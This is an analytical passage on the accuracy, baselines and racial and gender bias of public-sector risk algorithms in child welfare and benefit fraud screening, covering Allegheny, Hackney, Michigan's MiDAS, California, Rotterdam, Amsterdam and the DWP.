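These are the developers' own figures, and the test cases came from the same county and years as the training cases. The figures may also be too high. Each record was one child in one call, and many calls named several children. If the developers split the records at random without keeping families together, the model could have been tested on siblings of children it was trained on. This would matter most for a complex model that can memorise details. In early 2017 the team tried one, a random forest with about 730 variables, and its AUROC for foster care was 0.88, a suspiciously large improvement over the regression.

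Unlike Illinois, Allegheny compared its tool with baselines. The developers counted the calls that each of several simple rules would flag and had the model flag the same number. The table gives the share of flagged calls that led to a foster care placement within two years.

| Rule | Share of calls flagged | Placements, rule | Placements, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report came from a school, doctor, court or the police | 42% | 12% | 20% |
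| At least two reports in the past year | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| Both of the above | 15% | 14% | 30% |
| Child under seven and at least one report in the past year | 13% | 14% | 31% |

About 10% of all calls led to a placement, so the rules were only slightly better than random selection, and the model was clearly better than the rules. But yes-or-no rules are weak baselines, because they treat a family with two earlier reports the same as a family with nine. A fair baseline, like the formula that tied with COMPAS, would be a small regression on variables such as the child's age, the number of earlier reports and any earlier placement. The developers don't report one, so it is unknown how much the other hundred or so variables add.

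They also compared the tool with Structured Decision Making, a questionnaire that other agencies use. In Allegheny, the tool's highest-risk group was 23 times as likely to enter foster care as its lowest-risk group. For the questionnaire, the ratio was 9. The questionnaire's figures came from families in California who were followed for 18 months instead of two years, so they are weak evidence of how it would have performed in Allegheny.

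The remaining baseline was current staff practice. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 24% of the calls it would have rated low-risk and closed without investigation 25% of those it would have put in its highest-risk group. Within two years, 22% of cases in the highest-risk group led to a placement, compared with 2% in the low-risk group. So staff were often investigating families who were unlikely to need it. Some of these decisions may still have been right, because the score uses only a family's history, not what the caller reports.

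#### When the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault was miscalculating some of the model's inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) used this episode to study whether people follow an algorithm when it is wrong. The researchers could compare the scores staff had seen with the correct ones.

Staff decisions changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so staff had not simply ignored it. But they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, and in many of those cases they overrode it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, says that they used their experience and other information to send investigators to some families despite low scores. It also says that a larger share of investigated families went on to receive services than before the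 tool, which suggests that staff were better at choosing which families to investigate.

That last result has some weight because the county's policy was to keep the scores from investigators, so the scores could not have influenced which services they recommended. But the result still comes from comparing two periods, and other things may have changed between them.

The design probably helped the staff a lot. A worker who has just heard a caller describe a child's injuries knows something the score leaves out, and can notice when a low score makes no sense. Staff in Illinois who received an alert had no comparable way to check it. The fault is also a live gap that no test on old records could have found, because the model was sound and the error was in the live data fed to it.

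#### Racial disparity

When the developers ran the tool on historical data without race as an input, 51% of the children in the highest-risk group were black, compared with 19% in the low-risk group and 37% overall. Adding race changed the first two figures to 56% and 15% but barely improved accuracy, so the developers recommended leaving it out. They warned that other inputs, such as criminal records, would still carry some of the same information.

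The disagreement is about what happened once staff used the scores. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the tool on its own would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers who used it. The researchers had repeated the analysis from their original paper after the county sent them an updated dataset, and the main findings held.

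*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection algorithm, reports contrary evidence. Staff who could see the algorithm's score investigated low-risk black children and other low-risk children at more similar rates than staff who could not. The estimates were imprecise, but all had the same sign.

These findings are compatible. Stapleton and colleagues compared workers with an algorithm acting alone, while the experiment compared workers with and without a score. An algorithm can produce larger disparities on its own than workers do, yet make workers' decisions more equal when they see its scores, for example if a low score keeps them from investigating a family without good reason. Neither comparison shows whether the remaining disparity is justified. That depends on how often children in each group are in danger, which the county's outcome labels record only indirectly.

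### Hackney's early warning system

From 2015 the London borough of Hackney paid the company Xantura to help it find families in difficulty before they needed a social worker. Xantura's Early Help Profiling System combined records on matters such as school exclusions, rent arrears, domestic violence and antisocial behaviour. *Data scores as governance*, a study of such systems in British councils, explains that the risk model ran only when certain events occurred, such as a worsening pattern of exclusions. If the risk was high enough, the system sent a professional a written summary of the family's circumstances. The system was designed not to give a score, which avoided the confusion that percentages caused in Illinois.

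According to a guide to the programme that helped fund the system, over 80% of the Hackney households the system identified as most at risk were at risk. *Early Help Profiling System* (Stephenson, 2018) reported that around 80% of referrals across three trial councils had led to further intervention, and that the system had found nearly 400 additional Hackney families for a government support programme. The people behind the system predicted that it would save a typical borough at least £1.3 million a year.

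The 80% figure is a PPV, so it leaves out the families the system missed. It also doesn't show whether the system improved on what staff already knew, which was the relevant baseline. The system shared data only about people who were already working with an agency or professional. Many of them probably had known problems, so a list of such families could be 80% correct even if the council learned nothing new from it. The developers said that councils lacked the baseline data needed to measure the system's impact.

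Information the council released later comes closer to that test. According to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019), the system alerted the council to seven children it had not known about who would benefit from early help. The council had paid Xantura £361,400, or about £52,000 per child. This overstates the cost if some of the money was for other work, which Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* could not rule out. The seven children are also hard to reconcile with the 400 families, though the 400 may include families the council knew about but had not yet enrolled in the programme.

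The council ended the pilot in 2019 because it "had not been able to realise the expected benefits". It said that it had less data than expected and that the quality varied, so the system could not provide enough insight to justify further spending. These reasons resemble Eckerd's complaint about Illinois, but here they came from the buyer, and the system was a pilot. The council said that the alerts ran alongside its usual work and did not prompt any action, so their failure did little direct harm to families. Outsiders learned much less from the pilot than they could have. While it ran, the council refused to release the system's manuals because this might damage Xantura's commercial interests, and it did not tell families that it was using their data.

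### The English trial of 2020

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, ran a more open test by building its own models with four English local authorities, using three to seven years of their records. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) describes how each model predicted whether a case would escalate, at a point when a social worker had to decide whether to intervene. The eight outcomes included whether a child would enter care within a year of an assessment, and whether a case closed with no further action would come back within a year and become more serious.

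The researchers built four versions of the model for each outcome, 32 in all. Some used text from social workers' reports as well as ordinary data fields, and some learned only from earlier cases, as a system in real use would have to. Before seeing the results, the researchers set a pass mark of 65% precision (PPV), which they considered lower than a council should require in practice.

None of the 32 models passed. Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and were wrong about six out of ten of those they flagged. Adding the text improved predictions of some outcomes and worsened others. Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, suggested that changes in staff and working practices made old reports a poor guide to new ones. The trial predates today's language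 models, which might predict better from the same reports.

The models were not commercial products, so the trial can't show that any vendor's claims were false. But a vendor would have had to use the same kind of records. Sanders argued that anyone who says such prediction works should now publish how well their models perform.

The English trial's baseline was a pass mark, not a simple formula or social workers' decisions, so failing it doesn't show that a model is worse than either. If 5% of children have an outcome, a model that is right about 40% of those it flags does eight times better than random selection. Allegheny's tool would also have failed the English test by a wide margin, since only 27% of the riskiest fifth of calls led to foster care, yet it clearly did better than the county's simple rules. A PPV of 27% may be acceptable when a flag leads to a visit to check on a family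 and staff already investigate half of all calls, but it would be far too low if a flag led directly to removing a child.

Failures to flag children at risk are harder to excuse, because a social worker with a full caseload may take the lack of a flag as a reason to leave a family alone.

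## Unemployment fraud systems in Michigan and California

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS computer system issued fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefits, usually without a staff member checking the finding first. In California, a flag from a commercial product was enough to stop a person's payments. In Allegheny County and Hackney, by contrast, a person decided what to do about each family after seeing the system's output.

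### From a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* traces it to the 2008 recession, when state unemployment peaked at 15.3%. By 2010 the Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor general found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. The agency hired private vendors to automate the work, and the state laid off many of its staff.

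A fraud finding could begin when two records of a person's wages didn't match. Claimants reported their earnings weekly, but the agency often had only a quarterly total from the employer. To compare the two, it spread the total evenly over the quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

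Suppose a worker earns $800 a week for eight weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other five weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,400 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is about $492 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden $492 of earnings in each of the five weeks on benefits. The worker told the truth, and the same error would affect almost anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter and claimed straight away. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

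In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over MiDAS, claimants alleged that the system sent an automatic questionnaire and treated failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. Many of them had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to expect a questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years back, and the affected claims dated from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

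Workers had to repay the disputed benefits with interest and pay a penalty of four times the benefits. The worker in the example would owe $1,500 in benefits and $6,000 in penalties. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* describes a client, a disabled veteran, who had received $8,946 in benefits and was billed over $50,000.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. The agency sent many of its decisions to old addresses but treated a decision as final after the deadline, even if the claimant had never received it. It could then take the money it said they owed from wages, tax refunds or later benefits. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

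### How many findings were wrong

In 2016 Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 fraud findings from the MiDAS period. It overturned 20,965 of those it reviewed, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). According to InsuranceNewsNet, this error rate applied to findings that no human had reviewed.

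Two other figures in circulation, 92% and 85%, count different cases. The 92% comes from a February 2016 state audit, which found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal, so that group could have had an unusually high share of false findings. The 85% comes from the agency's full review, finished in August 2017. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that this review covered only cases that nobody had appealed.

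| Cases counted | Number | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that claimants appealed | not stated | 92% |
| First review of automated findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All automated findings in the full review, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings in which an investigator took part | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

If the 40,195 automated findings include the 22,427 from the first review, the agency must have overturned about 74% of the rest, so the first batch was worse than average. Kohl applies the 93% to all roughly 60,000 findings, which would make about 56,000 of them false, but the full review overturned 43,928.

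MiDAS had a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 15% when it acted alone and 56% when an investigator took part. Checking even a small sample of its decisions by hand before launch would have revealed an error rate this high.

The investigators' cases are the best available baseline, but a weak one. MiDAS had started those cases too, and the agency may have sent investigators the ones with more evidence. The comparison therefore can't show exactly how much a human check would have improved the automated cases, and it doesn't show how accurate the agency was before 2013.

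An error rate of 44% is very high for a baseline, and most of it seems to come from the wage rule. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and overturned 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter. Without those reversals, the agency would have overturned only about 13% of the cases. Investigators could do little to prevent errors while they applied the same faulty rule as the computer.

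The other reversals are evidence that the agency had asked little before deciding. In 15% of all reversals, it reached the claimant during the review and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision. In 5%, the agency found that it had not overpaid the person, so there could have been no fraud.

Some people whose fraud findings were reversed probably had hidden earnings, because the agency overturned findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. But the state had accused these people of fraud and fined them heavily, so it needed evidence for each accusation, and in most cases it had none that held up on review.

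### Penalty revenue and the vendor's account

Penalties and interest went into the agency's contingent fund. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, an increase of more than three times the cost of MiDAS. The legislature took $10 million from it in 2016 to help balance the state budget.

This has led critics to suspect that the state wanted the money. A Guardian report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes David Blanchard, a lawyer for some of the claimants, who described the state as "balancing the books" on the backs of its poor and jobless. Carr lists raising revenue among the system's intended purposes, along with improving efficiency and reducing fraud.

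After the full review, the agency said it would refund $20.8 million, about a seventh of the growth in the fund. If that figure is complete, most of the growth came from other sources, such as valid penalties or cases outside the review. The refunds were small partly because the agency had often collected nothing. Only 13% of the reversals it had made in staff-assisted cases by May 2017 led to a refund. However, House Democrats complained that the state had not explained how it calculated the $20.8 million, and that the sum left out late-payment penalties and court costs. The growth is also measured from the fund's 2011 balance, two years before MiDAS started.

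The accounts show that the agency had little financial incentive to look for mistakes, since a false fraud finding that nobody contested could bring in money, while an investigation took staff time. They don't establish that revenue was the aim.

The company that built MiDAS has said the system worked as the state intended. Kohl quotes the company's account, in which state officials asked for a change only after newspapers had made the matter a big enough issue: "I guess maybe you should turn it off now."

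State officials put more weight on the technology and on past management. In 2016 Dave Murray, a spokesman for the state's unemployment agency, said that trained staff had made every fraud decision since August 2015. The next year Wanda Stokes, who ran its parent agency, spoke of "serious problems from the past". In a later response to an audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that its ageing system and dependence on its vendor had made it difficult to make necessary changes.

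The vendor has an interest in blaming the agency, but the review supports it on an important point. Averaging wages was the agency's practice, and it produced most of the false findings even where staff took part. The agency also chose to issue findings without human review and was able to end that practice when it decided to, so dependence on the vendor can't explain why it waited almost two years. This doesn't clear the vendor of responsibility for the software, which Kohl calls faulty and over-calibrated.

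### The settlements and the replacement system

The state settled a federal lawsuit over MiDAS in early 2017. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in the state courts in 2015. In January 2024 Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The payments were meant to cover harm beyond the money the state had already returned. Carr describes people who had lost homes and cars or could no longer get a mortgage.

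The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the disputed benefits to 100%. But according to Kohl, the agency was still collecting in 2024 from some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

In 2023 Michigan signed a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS, at an estimated cost of $78 million. The agency planned to have the new system working by 2025. Meanwhile, other states had bought commercial software that, according to Kohl, was built on MiDAS.

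### California's 1.1 million flagged claims

California had a much larger fraud problem. During the pandemic, a temporary federal programme paid benefits to people such as the self-employed, largely on their own word. The state lost about $20 billion to fraud. Claims in the names of about 45,000 prisoners accounted for $810 million of that, according to KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022).

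In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had Pondera, a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters, screen nearly 10 million claims. The software compares claims with public and commercial records and flags warning signs such as an address shared by many claimants, or a claimant who is in prison or dead. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), filed with the Federal Trade Commission by the US privacy group EPIC, describes a version of the product that combines such alerts into a risk score from 0 to 100.

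The screening led the department to stop payments on 1.1 million claims without warning. People then had to prove their identity to get their money. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser, found that 600,000 of these claims were legitimate and that those workers went several weeks without benefits.

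#### What the PPV was

If the other 500,000 of the 1.1 million flagged claims were all fraudulent, the PPV was about 45%. EPIC uses this calculation to put the product's accuracy at 46%, but that figure is an upper limit because failing to verify an identity doesn't prove fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, while others may have given up after struggling to submit documents.

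It is unclear how many of the remaining flags were correct. In an early count, on 18 February 2021, about 409,000 people had verified their identities, 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to, and another 71,000 had given up or failed, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. The department classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud, which would give a positive predictive value (PPV) of 6%. The true figure is probably well above that, because identity thieves also have good reason to ignore the email, but no published count narrows the range.

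The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2022) repeats the department's statement that 37% of those who had to verify their identity did so. This lower figure matches the early count of 409,000, so it comes from an older count of the same group and doesn't conflict with the later 600,000.

The PPV also depends on which flags are counted. TPG Online Daily reports that the Thomson Reuters screen identified 3.5 million claims as potentially fraudulent, and that the department had already disqualified about 1.9 million of them. Including those could raise the PPV to as much as 83%. But flagging claims that staff had already stopped saved the state nothing, and a disqualification was poor evidence of fraud. During the pandemic, the department disqualified 3.4 million claims for missing paperwork while each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of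 those claimants appealed, and 78% of them won.

The product may still have done much better than random selection. The state estimated that $20 billion of the $181 billion in benefits, or 11%, was fraudulent. If the share of fraudulent claims was similar, a PPV of 45% would be about four times what random selection would achieve, while a PPV of 6% would be worse than random. The department could have settled this by checking a random sample of claims that the product had not flagged, which would also have allowed it to estimate how much fraud the product missed.

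Even the favourable figure may not hold in ordinary times. About 94% of the estimated fraud was in the expired temporary federal programmes, and the Legislative Analyst's Office puts fraud in the regular state programme at probably less than 1% of claims. A flag that raises the chance of fraud from 11% to 45% multiplies the odds by between six and seven. If 1% of all claims were fraudulent, the same multiplier would mean that only about 6% of flagged claims were fraudulent. In 2022 the office advised legislators to reject funding for the anti-fraud contracts, partly because the main source of the fraud was gone.

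#### The department's and the company's defence

Nancy Farias, then the new director of the California Employment Development Department, told legislators that people had underestimated the amount of identity theft and that it was still going on. The department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* credits the Thomson Reuters product with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020 and 247,220 in 2021. It also reports changes in January 2022 meant to reduce the number of legitimate claimants affected.

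The assessment describes a plan to compare the product's flags with the department's final decision on each claim, which is the right test, but it gives no error rates. Some information about the product remained proprietary, according to the assessment. The 2020 total of 703,378 is also hard to interpret, because the department introduced the product only that December and the total is close to the number of flagged claimants who had not verified their identity by the following February. The department may have counted many of them as fraudsters. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that the department did so in its estimate of fraud in the state programme.

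Thomson Reuters does not appear to have replied publicly to the count of 600,000 legitimate claims. Its main defence came before that count, in a 2021 statement reported by Government Technology, which said California had used Pondera's technology to prevent $60 billion in fraudulent claims. In its own assessment, the department credits the product with about $10.5 billion for 2020 and 2021 together.

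The company could make a better argument from its terms of use. According to EPIC, the product's web page prohibits customers from using it to determine eligibility for government benefits, and a design document describes the alerts as signs that a case needs further review. On that view, the product supplied leads, and the department misused them by cutting off payments before reviewing the cases. EPIC responds that the company sells the product to benefit agencies for vetting applicants, so the disclaimer conflicts with its marketing.

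The same flags would have done far less damage if the department had given people 30 days to prove their identity before stopping payments, as the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested. At the average pre-pandemic benefit of $330 a week, paying 500,000 fraudulent claims for those 30 days could have cost about $700 million. But stopping payments immediately withheld up to $200 million a week from the 600,000 legitimate claimants, many of whom had little else to live on.

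## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Britain

Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used risk scores only to choose which welfare claimants staff would check. This meant a false flag did less harm than in Michigan or California, though it could still lead to a home visit or a suspended payment. A company supplied Rotterdam's first model. Amsterdam and the DWP built their own, so a vendor's sales claims can't explain any gap in their results.

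### Rotterdam's risk model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. In 2017 the city began ranking them with a model that the consultancy Accenture helped build. Accenture held up its "sophisticated data-driven approach" as an example to other cities, according to the Pulitzer Center. Rotterdam took over development in 2018. It retrained the model every year and changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

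The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, asked governments across Europe for the code and data behind their welfare fraud models. Only Rotterdam handed over a working model, the version from 2020 and 2021. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city refused to release the training data. However, it sent a web file with charts of each variable, and the file's code still contained the individual records, without names.

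The model consisted of 500 small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Together they gave each person a score between 0 and 1. The city referred people in the top 10% for investigation, and on average it investigated the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) states that the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, but at 1,000 investigations a year the number can't have been nearly that high.

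The 315 variables included age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. Age mattered most, nearly three times as much as the next variable, and younger people scored higher. Yet only 52 of the roughly 12,700 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. The scores for the group rated riskiest were therefore based on very little data. The city could not explain one of the language codes, a 0, and people with that code were overrepresented among the high scores.

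#### Accuracy beside random selection

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. When the city investigated a random sample, it found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, 1,000 investigations using the model would find about 315 breaches, compared with 210 using random selection, and about 685 would find none.

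A flag of that quality multiplies the odds of a breach by about 1.7, compared with five in the invented agency. The city also shared the model's ROC curve, which ran only slightly above the diagonal that guessing would produce. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed it for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the model did find an extra 105 breaches per 1,000 investigations, but that gain is small for a model using 315 variables. A formula using age and a few other facts might have done as well, but no such comparison appears to be public.

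A breach could also be an honest mistake rather than fraud, and flagging such a mistake still counted as a success for the model. Welfare recipients must report changes in their income or living situation, and the city said it wanted to find unreported changes quickly so that people did not receive too much or too little for long.

#### Who scored high

Braun and colleagues tested what drove the scores by copying the data, changing one characteristic for everyone in the copy and running the model again. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to land in the top tenth as the same people with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men. When the journalists changed several traits at once, the model flagged more than five times as many people in a copy where everyone was a migrant mother as in one where everyone was a single Dutch man.

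These tests are good evidence of how the model worked, but they can't show whether the score differences matched real differences in rule-breaking, because the city withheld the outcomes of its investigations. Some of the altered records also describe kinds of people who are rare, such as 60-year-olds with small children.

The city accepted the findings on bias and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It agreed that the Dutch language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, said it had released the model so that it and other governments could learn from the results. The city also confirmed that its code included a script for checking whether some groups were overrepresented among the high scores, but that it had never used the script.

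The city's reasons for stopping also concerned bias. It says it found bias that it could not remove, and the Pulitzer Center mentions a critical ethical review commissioned by the Dutch government. Neither account gives weak accuracy as a reason, although the city's own documents recorded it.

Accenture's praise for its approach dates from the launch and doesn't address these problems. The company could fairly object, though, that the version Lighthouse tested had been under the city's control for at least two years. No accuracy figure for Accenture's original version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether that version already had the weakness or Rotterdam introduced it.

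### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful on human rights grounds (Galdón-Clavell, 2026, *Applied and Filtered*). The following year, Amsterdam began work on its own model, Smart Check, and took much more care than Rotterdam had.

Smart Check scored new welfare applications, not existing recipients. Staff normally read each application and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, and the model was meant to take over that first reading. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* lists the city's aims: to investigate fewer people while rejecting a higher share of those investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to do better than caseworkers. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender and ethnicity, and its method let staff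 see how each fact affected the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city also took outside advice. A citizen council on work and income, the Participatieraad, commented on the design, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for almost two years, was astonished to hear in early 2023 that it planned to score every applicant (Braun, Geiger and Guo, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, 2025).

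#### Before the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| All applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
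| Applicants flagged, among those not worth investigating | 26% | 44% |

Three of the four rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The second suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, a model generally can't equalise all four measures. The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

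Caseworkers were also biased, but in different directions. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed slightly less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on.

The same figures also show how weak the model was. They imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating, and that the model's flag multiplied those odds by only about 1.7 for Dutch applicants and 1.35 for non-Dutch applicants. In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If roughly 7% of applicants were worth investigating and the multipliers stayed the same, about nine in ten of the model's flags would be wrong.

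To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. The model then learned a weaker link between nationality and suspicion. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the correction covered only nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

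#### During the pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application, and this time a flag led to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men.

The model also missed its main target. Investigations went up instead of down, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. This comparison is imprecise because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could only compare the pilot with the caseworkers' earlier results, not with their decisions on the same applications.

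Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, so the model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have cut the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have improved the ranking or removed the new bias. The cause of that bias is less clear, though some of it may have been chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

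In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project. The Pulitzer Center attributes the decision to the biases that remained in live use, including the one against women. By then the city also knew that the model had not reduced investigations, which alone would have been enough reason to shelve it.

Amsterdam used no vendor, had no trade secrets to protect and sincerely wanted its system to be fair, yet the system still performed worse in live use than in testing. The city had, however, stated aims against which the pilot could be judged a failure. Lighthouse's analysis depends on the city's honesty, because the city ran the tests on its own records, returned only totals and couldn't reproduce all of its earlier results exactly. But the totals reflected poorly on the system and largely agreed with internal reports.

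### Britain's housing benefit score

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay rent. Local councils administer it, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sets the rules and pays most of the cost. In 2020 the DWP told councils to review the 400,000 claims, out of more than three million, that scored highest on a new risk model. In a full review, the claimant has to supply all their details and evidence again.

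Analysts at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) appear to have built the model themselves. The DWP's *A5/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, describes ordinary logistic and linear equations with 11 inputs, including age, gender, savings, type of tenancy and number of dependants. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the model involves no machine learning. The newspaper at first linked a private supplier's product to the scoring, then corrected this because the product only processes cases the model has already chosen.

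The circular justified the scheme with a 2019 pilot in 16 councils, in which 64% of reviews of high-risk claims changed the award, compared with 22% of reviews of medium-risk claims. Live results were much lower:

| Period | Councils taking part | High-risk reviews that found a wrong award |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 pilot | 16 | 64% |
| 2020–21 | Those that opted in, from October 2020 | 37% |
| 2021–22 | Those that did not opt out | 34% |
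| 2022–23 | Compulsory for all | 37% |

*Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, by Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group that obtained the live figures, gives the pilot result as 68%, but the department's circular gives 64%. The group counts almost 380,000 reviews of correct claims over three years, about 200,000 more than the pilot suggested. The Guardian puts the cost of fruitless checks at £4.4 million. At the original rate of £21.43 a review, that would pay for only about 205,000 reviews, so the figure seems to cover only those beyond the number expected from the pilot. All 380,000 would have cost about £8.1 million.

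Even so, the scheme saved £2.71 for every pound spent on reviews in 2021–22. A low hit rate can still produce good savings if the errors are large. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports a similar result for another DWP programme, Targeted Case Review. In 2024–25, 20% of the claims the programme reviewed were incorrect, fewer than the department had expected, yet savings over three years were 11% above forecast.

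These sums leave out what claimants lose when their payments stop. Test Valley Borough Council warns in *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* that it will suspend a claim if the review is not complete within a month. Big Brother Watch says that thousands of people have had payments suspended or ended for not replying in time. However, the Guardian quotes an Information Commissioner's inquiry into algorithms at 11 councils, which found no evidence that the algorithms had harmed claimants.

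#### Why the hit rate fell

The 16 pilot councils may have been unusual. They might have had more unreported changes to find, or staff who were better at finding them, and the circular doesn't explain how the department chose them. If keen councils get better results, the live hit rate should have dropped when the scheme became compulsory. It rose from 34% to 37%, but this is only weak evidence that the original 16 were typical.

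Another possible reason for the fall is that the pilot's "high risk" group was smaller and riskier than the live one, for which the department set the cut-off at 400,000 claims. But this would explain the whole fall only if about two-thirds of the live reviews were of claims like the pilot's medium-risk ones, which seems a lot.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain much of the 27-point drop from the pilot's result. It is a common reason for schemes to do worse after a pilot, because when an agency tries several and expands the one with the best result, some of that result was probably luck. But even with only 500 high-risk reviews, luck would typically have moved the pilot's result by about four percentage points either way. The margin would be wider if results varied a lot between councils, but the results from the three live years were also very close to one another.

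Changes in claimants' circumstances during the pandemic should have lowered the hit rate. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Appendix A*, a set of answers about how it rates councils, says that fewer people had the longer hours or higher self-employed earnings that usually reduce an award. This is a reasonable explanation for the rate in 2020–21, but not in 2022–23, when restrictions had ended and the rate was still 37%.

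The move of working-age claimants to Universal Credit, which is replacing housing benefit for most of them, was a more lasting change. Housing benefit claims fell by almost 12% in the year to August 2020. Many of the remaining claimants were pensioners, whose incomes change less often, or tenants in supported housing, such as hostels with care staff.

The model's outcome label was flawed because it counted any recorded fall in an award or end to a claim, whether or not the claimant had failed to report something. Supported housing claims scored high because they are expensive and two or three times as likely to end as others. But if a tenant moves out and the council hears about it straight away, there is no error for a review to find. Councils complained that these claims made up a large part of their high-risk lists, according to a second Department for Work and Pensions *Appendix A*, which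 answers questions about the reviews. The department then let councils decide which of these claims were worth reviewing.

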